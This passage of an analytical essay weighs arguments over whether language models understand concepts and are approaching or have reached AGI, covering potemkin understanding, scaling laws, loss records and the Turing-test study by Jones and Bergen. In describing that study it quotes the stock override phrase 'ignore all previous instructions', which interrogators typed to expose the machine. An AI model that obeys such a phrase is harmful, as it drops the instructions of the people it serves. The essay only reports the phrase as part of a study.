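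Block suggested that a smaller table might pass the Turing test with a few tricks, like those of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which picked out keywords and returned stock responses. He pointed out that the machine wouldn't have to be perfect, since people get bored and misread things. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) estimates that the full table would have about 10^17,500 branching points and argues that simple tricks would barely shrink it. To shrink it enough, programmers would have to solve hard problems about how people represent knowledge and follow a conversation, and the program would no longer be trivial.

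Block also says that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own. Nobody writes a language model's replies in advance, so his conclusion about the lookup machine doesn't automatically apply to the model. To tell whether it does, we would need to know what the model learned in training.

Lookup is still a realistic worry for a fixed benchmark, because a test with 500 questions needs only 500 stored answers. A system can also do well without storing answers, by using clues in the wording. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early Google language model, came close to human performance on a test that asked which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then found that certain words, such as "not", helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the questions to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing,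 which showed that it could reliably use the clues but not the arguments.

### Tests that assume human mistakes

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a good exam for people might be a bad one for models. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept. This works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and teachers can choose questions that reveal those misunderstandings.

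They express this formally. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible examples of a haiku. An interpretation f labels each string 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings S such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on S equals f*, so a person who labels every string in S correctly must have understood the concept.

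For example, a haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose everyone who gets the pattern wrong thinks it is 5-8-5. Then a single 5-8-5 poem is a keystone, because any person who rejects it must know the right pattern. But a model might reject this poem and still accept poems with four lines, a mistake that no person in the example makes. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. A potemkin is any string that the model gets wrong despite answering the keystone correctly.

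They show that keystones are valid tests for models if models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways people can. This condition is stricter than necessary, because an exam would also work if its questions caught every misunderstanding that models have. But someone would have to identify those misunderstandings, and experience with human students might be a poor guide.

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples as genuine or not, to generate an example under certain constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They also measured incoherence by having each model generate an example or a non-example, then asking it in a separate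 query whether that output was an example of the concept.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
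| **All models tested** | **0.55** | **0.40** | **0.40** | **0.22** |

The figures for generating and editing are ordinary error rates, so the models failed 40% of those tasks. For classifying and incoherence, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean no better than guessing. The overall classifying score of 0.55 therefore means that models misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples. (The overall incoherence score also includes o1-mini and o3-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models.)

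This is good evidence that those models could not reliably use every concept they could define. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. It would be strange for a person to do all three.

It is harder to say how many of the other errors were equally inhuman, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to a comparison group of people. They rely on selected examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Some tasks were demanding. One asked for a table of payoffs in a game, with no number repeated and a specified number of outcomes in which no player could do better without another doing worse. A person might understand this idea and still make a mistake in the table. Results also varied greatly by subject. Gemini-2.0 failed every game-theory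 generation task, while Claude-3.5 made no errors when generating or editing examples of psychological biases. Difficulty with numbers and constraints may therefore explain some of the failures.

The incoherence results suggest that models fail in different ways. GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 often gave contradictory answers, but the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini almost never did. DeepSeek-R1 still failed about half the editing tasks, so a model can give consistent answers that are wrong.

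In a second automated test, each model answered a standard exam question, wrote related questions, answered those and then graded its own answers. Mancoridis and colleagues treated any unexpected grade as a sign of misunderstanding. The overall score was 0.62, where 1 again means chance, and o3-mini scored 0.66, although its incoherence on the simpler test was near zero. A model's apparent consistency therefore depends heavily on the test.

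The newest models in these experiments, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, came out in January 2025, so the published rates don't measure how often the models of late 2026 fail to apply concepts they can define. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a related test in which models judged whether altered definitions of technical terms were correct. Every model missed the problem in 69 of the false definitions, although many of the changes were subtle enough to be difficult for people too.

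In 78 other cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. The researchers think the reasoning models' broad knowledge let them fill in what the definition left out, so they overlooked the omission. If so, these models failed partly because they knew the concept. A wrong answer, like a right one, may therefore not mean the same thing in a model as it does in a student.

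A nonhuman pattern of mistakes doesn't prove that a model understands nothing. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that enormous systems of statistical correlations might amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding, and give the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold as an example. They also ask whether we should still call such correlations "shortcuts" if they let a machine do everything that human concepts let people do. People who want to use a model can measure its reliability directly without settling that question. For example, someone who needs sonnets can ask for a hundred and check the rhymes, rather than assume that the model can write a sonnet because it can define one.

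## The argument that better language models are not progress toward AGI

Marcus and other critics accept that language models keep getting more useful but deny that this brings general intelligence any closer. However, if nobody can say what AGI is, "no clear progress" toward it is as hard to test as Brockman's "70 to 80% there". Steve Newman had this difficulty in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*. "Current AIs aren't AGI," he wrote in August 2025. "But I don't know why." He suspected that memory, continuous learning or judgement was missing, but found each debatable.

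### Making the claim testable

Critics can judge language models by the definitions of AGI that AI companies and their supporters use. This makes the critics' argument testable, but the evidence goes against it. Under the Hendrycks definition, which Marcus helped write, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, and R&D World reported Brockman as saying that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a user's tasks to about 80%. Nobody counted the tasks, but few people who use the models at work would say that the share had stayed the same.

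A better option is to name something that AGI would need and argue that models aren't acquiring it. Marcus usually chooses reliability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, publishes a well-known graph of the length of software tasks that models can complete. Marcus objects that the graph is based on a 50% success rate, and he would like to see the curves for 95% and 99%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at 80% success, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than influential forecasts implied. But it did grow, so this is evidence that reliability is improving slowly, not that it has stopped improving.

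Critics can also argue that improving language models will never be enough to reach AGI. Before he left Meta, Yann LeCun said that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the age of scaling has ended and the field needs new research. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes both men, but finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. To make this argument, critics need to identify one ability that any AGI must have and explain why language models can't acquire it, but they don't need a full definition of AGI.

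### The taller tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades criticising AI researchers for announcing first steps toward intelligence. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credited his brother Stuart, an engineer, with the remark that this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Climbing brings the monkey closer to the moon but will never get it there. The first-step fallacy is to assume that simple programs and full intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any improvement in the programs is progress toward full intelligence.

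Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She noted that people had greeted Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and GPT-3 in turn as steps toward general AI. Like Dreyfus, she thought common sense was the obstacle on the supposed continuum from such systems to general AI.

Deep Blue is a good example of the fallacy of treating any improvement as progress toward AGI, since better chess programs did not lead to general machines. But the comparison to climbing a tree to reach the moon works only because we already know that trees are short and the moon is far away. Neither the improvement of language models nor the example of Deep Blue is enough to establish whether language models are approaching AGI. We need evidence about the limits of language modeling itself.

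In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, developers would be wasting their money on practice environments. Developers pay a whole industry of suppliers to build these environments, in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't need special training for every program they might use, because they pick up most of them on the job. Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares paying experts to write out examples of their reasoning with the expert systems of earlier decades. Millidge thinks the need for such examples suggests that models lack "the critical core of learning".

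One reply is that teaching a skill once and copying it to every user is more efficient than having each copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but it is less convincing for a skill that only one company needs. His argument is good evidence that the models of late 2025 learned poorly from experience and that their developers knew it. It doesn't show that the methods used to build them could never produce a better learner.

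### The argument from blunders

Marcus and Ernest Davis concluded in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, August 2020) that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but little about how they relate to the world, and that more data would not fix this. They had given GPT-3 the beginnings of short everyday stories and asked it to continue them. In one, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, and GPT-3 wrote that the lawyer decides to wear a bathing suit to court.

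A single mistake of this kind is weak evidence, because GPT-3 was continuing a story, and a story in which someone sniffs a drink and then swallows it might well end in poisoning. It also doesn't follow from one model's silly mistakes that models of this kind will always make them. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried a number of Marcus's published questions on newer models and found that they answered many correctly. But those models might have seen the questions in training, so a fair test would use new questions of the same kind.

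In his debate with Aaronson, Steven Pinker treated the mistakes as evidence about a different question, whether human language works like GPT-3. As further evidence that it does not, he noted that GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training, which he compared to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. Correcting the mistakes does not weaken this argument, but as Pinker pointed out, an artificial system can match or exceed a natural one while working differently, as aeroplanes do.

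Pinker was less successful on the engineering question. He doubted that larger models would avoid the blunders and noted that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. People now use language models for both. Aaronson had said what he would look for by the end of the decade, including whether the models could reject absurd premises and produce original mathematical proofs. OpenAI says its models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when the company upgraded to one with a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

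Marcus still finds blunders, and R&D World reports that his recent examples include models that can't label the parts of an elephant and models that draw five hands when asked for three. Brockman agrees that current models fail at some very basic tasks. These failures are good evidence against the claim that a model already has the breadth of human abilities, but poor evidence that models have made no progress, because critics now have to look for failures on different tasks than before.

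### Compounding errors

Since 2023 LeCun has argued that there is a mathematical reason why language models can't be trusted with long answers. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose every step has a probability *e* of taking the answer off the rails for good. The chance that all *n* steps are correct is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of *e* = 0.01 per step, the model has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. Cutting the error rate to a tenth raises the chance for 1,000 steps to 37%, but the chance for 10,000 is still below 0.01%. Better training lets the model complete more steps, but its chance of success falls toward zero as the number of steps grows, so LeCun concluded that only a major redesign would help.

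The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that errors are independent of one another. More importantly, it assumes that nothing can repair an error. Suppose instead that after a mistake, the system has a probability *r* of noticing and fixing it at each later step. The chance that it is on the right track after *n* steps becomes

*r*/(*e* + *r*) + *e*/(*e* + *r*) · (1 − *e* − *r*)^*n*

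If *r* is 0, this reduces to LeCun's formula. If *r* is 0.2 and *e* is still 0.01, the first term is 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, and the second soon shrinks to almost nothing. The system then has about a 95% chance of being on track after either 100 or 1,000 steps.

In 2023 most models answered straight through, with little opportunity to go back. Reasoning models can write down a wrong idea, check it and reject it, as in the riddle where a model considered a pencil and a candle before settling on a coffee bean. A harness also helps by running the model's code and returning the error messages. If models really made an error they couldn't correct on 1% of tokens, they would write a correct 10,000-token proof about once in 10^44 attempts.

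Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as an email sent to the wrong person, and others go unnoticed because no test covers them. If 1% of the errors in the example are of either kind, the rate of permanent errors is 0.0001 per step. The system then has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a permanent error, but only a 37% chance of completing 10,000. The chance of success still falls as tasks get longer, as LeCun argued, but a hundred times more slowly. If long tasks fail in this way, a system that finishes sixteen-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about fourteen minutes. This is why Marcus's demand for higher success rates matters.

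The argument therefore identifies a real engineering problem, and developers treat it as one. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois discusses reducing step-by-step error rates in connection with the release of GPT-5.5. But the formula gives no reason to think that *e* has a minimum or that *r* must be zero.

### A proof that learning human intelligence is intractable

Iris van Rooij and five colleagues make the most ambitious argument. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they claim to prove that no practical method can learn human-like intelligence from data.

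The argument concerns an imagined engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method. She has to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that behaves as a person might at least slightly more often than chance would. The claim is that this task is intractable, meaning the computing time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the situations. If the time grew with the cube of the size, doubling the size from 50 to 100 would multiply the time by 8. If it grew as 2^*n*, the same doubling would multiply it by about 10^15.

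The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve this problem quickly could also quickly solve another one that computer scientists believe has no quick solution. In the other problem, we receive samples from an unknown source, knowing that either a short program reproduces the source perfectly or no short program does better than chance, and we have to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, we could run it on the samples and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve the other problem quickly, so she can't have such a method.

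In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto identified the gap in the proof. The reduction gives Dr Ingenia's method samples from any source, but her method only needs to work on human behaviour. It might fail on the strange sources that make the other problem hard and still learn what people do. Similarly, timetabling is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, but schools produce timetables every year because real schools are not the worst possible cases.

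Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. It would also require accounting for the assumptions, or inductive biases, that a real learning system brings to its data. The appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem had the same weakness, because the theorem averages over structureless problems that nobody meets in practice.

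Defenders of the proof could answer that nobody has shown human behaviour to be an easy case either. That is true, but it leaves the question as open as it was before the proof. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance, which suggests that human behaviour has a good deal of structure that machines can learn with a feasible amount of computation. This is compatible with a theorem about how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. Even a repaired proof, though, would concern machines that behave like people, whereas Gubrud's definition requires only machines that can do people's work.

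### What scaling laws predict

Supporters of language models have a measurement on their side. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's loss on new text falls as a power law in computing power, data and parameters, a result that the podcast CoRecursive uses to explain why adding more chips worked so well. For computing power *C*, the relationship was roughly

loss = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05

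where *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so it falls by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Later versions of the formula add a floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable even for a perfect model. OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is for its own test data.

The law therefore predicts diminishing returns. If a model started at a loss of 1.00, three successive tenfold increases in compute would lower it to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. Each improvement would be smaller than the last and require ten times as much compute. A disappointing new model may have exactly the loss that the law predicts.

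### The claims that scaling had ended

In late 2024 Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with recent large training runs. OpenAI's Orion had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* covers both these reports and a rebuttal from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said that Anthropic's unreleased large model had performed well and that the company was using it to produce training data for a smaller, cheaper one.

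In 2025, many people found GPT-4.5 underwhelming, and Marcus said that Meta's Llama 4 "fell off the curve" and that GPT-5 was "just okay". He argued that scaling laws, like Moore's Law for chip density, are empirical observations that can stop holding. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, also argued that scaling was driving less progress. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he added that the slowdown is hard to describe because pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning each behave differently.

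Marcus is right that no law of nature guarantees the trend, but GPT-5 was a poor test of it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less computing power for pre-training than GPT-4.5. To continue the earlier trend, OpenAI would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips it had at the start of 2025, and it also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve models through post-training. The article concludes that scaling had paused.

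### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed this as the first such evidence from a closed laboratory that pre-training was still improving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

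Scaling alone doesn't explain a bend like this. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the power law predicts that each year's fall will be slightly smaller than the last. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power and in smaller part to help from AI systems, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

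In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied the accumulated research all at once. Brockman's description of the model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition fits this account. If it is right, the steep stretch should end when the backlog of research runs out, so the losses of 2027 will help to decide between the explanations.

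The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of code is small. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it released GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change may have hidden some progress in 2024, but it can't easily explain a bend two years later.

Other companies' figures suggest that at least some of the improvement is probably real. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to the figure for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

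Much of the improvement in language models comes from better data and algorithms rather than greater size. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training and many recent gains came from better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the proportions may differ at full size. LeCun could therefore be right that *scaling* language models won't produce human-level AI, even if language models keep improving for other reasons.

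### Progress toward what?

Loss is about as clear a measure of progress as AI research has. Researchers can agree on the text, the formula and which model did better without defining intelligence. The claim of "no clear progress" is false if it means that language models have stopped improving at the task they are trained on.

A lower loss doesn't always mean a more capable model, though. Kaplan compared the losses of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

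| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gain largely to reinforcement learning. The table also suggests that critics dismissed GPT-4.5 too quickly, since it beat GPT-4o by 10 points.

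Gains from reinforcement learning may be narrower than gains from better prediction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure uses unusual programming tasks and allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused on such conditions in recent training. Patel would expect this result if models acquire skills one at a time.

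A model can predict text well and still be wrong about the facts. If most people who write about a battle give the wrong date, a model lowers its loss by predicting that date. More generally, Google DeepMind researchers have said that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Above all, no value of the loss corresponds to AGI, so measuring the loss precisely doesn't show whether lowering it leads there. Supporters can reply that lower loss has repeatedly brought abilities that nobody had trained for directly, but they have identified these abilities only afterwards. OpenAI expects more to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. To use the loss record as evidence about AGI, supporters would have to name an ability that AGI requires and predict the loss at which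 it will appear. Critics could make the opposite prediction by naming a required ability that will still be missing.

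## The argument that general intelligence has already been built

Some researchers think machines already have general intelligence. In 2023 a team at Microsoft wrote that GPT-4 showed "sparks of AGI", as Scientific American reported. The same year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced that AGI had arrived. Their evidence was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

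Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task because he thinks mastering it brings much broader abilities. Musser notes that this isn't true of people, who can still do maths, play chess and compose music after brain damage leaves them unable to speak or understand words. But Agüera y Arcas thinks a language model's linguistic and reasoning abilities aren't cleanly separated, so people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. Like *Levels of AGI*, he treats skill as independent of generality.

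Generality can't be completely independent of performance, though. ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, accepted any sentence a user typed, but nobody calls it general. A general system has to handle a wide range of requests at least fairly well, so supporters of the argument need to specify how well.

### Sufficient breadth and depth

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment article in Nature, starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Chen, Belkin and their two co-authors work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. They describe general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of ability, which means performing strongly in each of mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and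 creative work. They set the meaning of "sufficient" by clear cases, which include people and exclude pocket calculators, and accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

Erika Johnson, writing for the university, lists what they think general intelligence does not require. It doesn't have to be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or cover every task, since no individual can do everything. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or exceed human ability.

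They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 they judged that the best language models had met the requirements of the first two.

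The argument is conditional. Chen says that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran says the article calls the view that nobody has general intelligence coherent, but sets it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. So the argument doesn't answer Pinker or Gopnik.

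Very uneven systems are harder to judge, because the clear cases don't tell us how to classify them. People's gaps are mostly in skills they never learned, such as Finnish or organic chemistry. GPT-5, however, scored zero for long-term memory storage on the Hendrycks test, while nearly every adult can remember what happened yesterday. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares such gaps to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and doesn't think they rule out general intelligence. We do call people with severe amnesia intelligent, and they would meet the "sufficient breadth and depth" standard. But they would fail the definition that Chen and colleagues started from, which requires being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related objection, that human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities,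 so the answer to the question in the article's title is "yes in a sense" and also no.

### Answers to the main objections

Critics often say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Will Conner, another Daily Nous commenter, objects that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals. He thinks the serious version of the objection is that a general intelligence must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. The alien example doesn't address that version, but language models now get some feedback of this kind when a harness runs their code and returns the errors.

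Chen and colleagues answer the objection that language models don't set their own goals by comparing the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. An oracle that was always right would be intelligent. But running a shop for a year includes noticing problems that nobody has asked about, which seems to be one of the cognitive tasks that humans do.

When critics object that models state falsehoods, proponents reply that people also have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently. A commenter responds that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where their knowledge ends, while a language model's errors are unpredictable. If that is right, the error rate matters less than whether the system can identify when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers can measure.

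Models also need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took one year. This argument suits chess, where we care only about the finished skill, better than general intelligence, which by Goertzel and Pennachin's definition includes learning to solve new problems. If we needed someone to master an unfamiliar game by next month, we would choose the faster learner. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would learn better. No human meets that standard, so a model's failure to meet it isn't evidence that it lacks human-level intelligence.

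Their answer about world models is the most contentious. They say having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This defines an internal model by the answers it produces, so anyone persuaded by Searle's Chinese room argument will reject this definition.

### What the Turing test measured

Supporters can cite a controlled experiment for the lowest tier. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Nature article.) In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a machine on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person.

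Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others were also given the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, usually replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would produce a share of 50%.

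| System | Online workers | Undergraduates | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1 with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1 without persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. But the median game had only eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did.

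Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct measure of intelligence, and their results support that description. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it is far more capable at almost any task. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without giving it any new ability, partly by telling it to seem less knowledgeable. Jones and Bergen argue that style can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person each time. This is a good reply, but the real person was also making small talk. The experiment is strong evidence of adequate conversation, which the lowest tier requires. Chen and colleagues have to rely on their expert tier for anything beyond that.

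### Have supporters redefined AGI?

Nature later published a short reply by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They say that Chen and colleagues can claim success only by replacing this with high scores on well-known tests.

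The history is less clear than that. Goertzel and Pennachin required a machine to handle unfamiliar problems, but Gubrud's earlier definition was mainly about what work a machine could take over. The reply also cites Legg and Hutter's formula as the older standard. That formula adds up an agent's rewards regardless of how the agent gets them, so it fits badly with the reply's other main claim, that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence.

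Quattrociocchi and colleagues support this second claim with a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen. We shouldn't conclude that the pigeons could reason abstractly. But we find out what pigeons can't do by watching them fail at other tasks, which is also evidence from behaviour. The example is a good warning against relying on one kind of task, and Chen and colleagues themselves say that no single test is decisive.

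The reply also cites economic evidence, including Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because firms can be slow to adopt even a very capable machine. A medical study cited in the reply is more relevant. The models it tested still answered accurately when key information was missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the test conditions. A system that understood the cases should have become less accurate without the key information and remained reliable after the small changes.

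### The study of news sources

Their most detailed evidence comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote. According to the reply, models often reached the same verdicts as people about the reliability of news outlets but used different criteria, and they answered confidently where people held back.

In one of the study's two main parts, six models read the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets and labelled each one reliable or unreliable. Loru and colleagues compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose experts rate news sites. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the unreliable outlets, but two of them labelled about a third of the reliable ones unreliable. The models made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets. Loru and colleagues suspect that the models associate the vocabulary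 of such outlets with misinformation, which would be the kind of pattern matching critics describe.

The other part compared 50 non-experts in Rome with a set of agents running on the model Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 27 Italian outlets. Both groups followed a fixed procedure in which they chose and ranked five criteria, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict.

The results don't fit the reply's description very well. The agents and the people agreed about unreliable outlets, but the agents rejected 77% of those that people considered reliable. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relationship to NewsGuard's, while the agents identified every unreliable outlet. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first, but the agents then gave more weight to whether a site disclosed its owners, as professional fact-checkers do, and people gave more weight to tone and writing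 style. The published results include verdicts and rankings but no measure of confidence.

Another finding helps the critics more. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy when it saw only an outlet's web address, compared with 0.86 when it could read the homepage, so it was relying heavily on what it had already learned about the outlet. But people do this too. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi says that human readers consider whether an outlet has a history of careful reporting, and that language models can't carry out such steps. The web-address test suggests that they can do something similar.

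The study gives good evidence that one model and fifty non-experts weighed different things, but it doesn't establish that only the people were exercising judgement.

### When there is another explanation

Chen and colleagues say that we credit other people with intelligence without looking inside their heads, because intelligence is the best explanation for what they do. Philosophers call this *inference to the best explanation*. The conclusion is only as good as the comparison with other explanations, and an obvious alternative for language models is that they learned from an enormous amount of text written by intelligent people.

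In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in language models than in people. We don't fully understand how human minds work, so we have no explanation other than intelligence for what people do. But engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of next-word prediction. Vannacci considers this principle enough to explain the models' behaviour. He thinks that establishing their intelligence would require finding behaviour that the mechanism can't fully account for.

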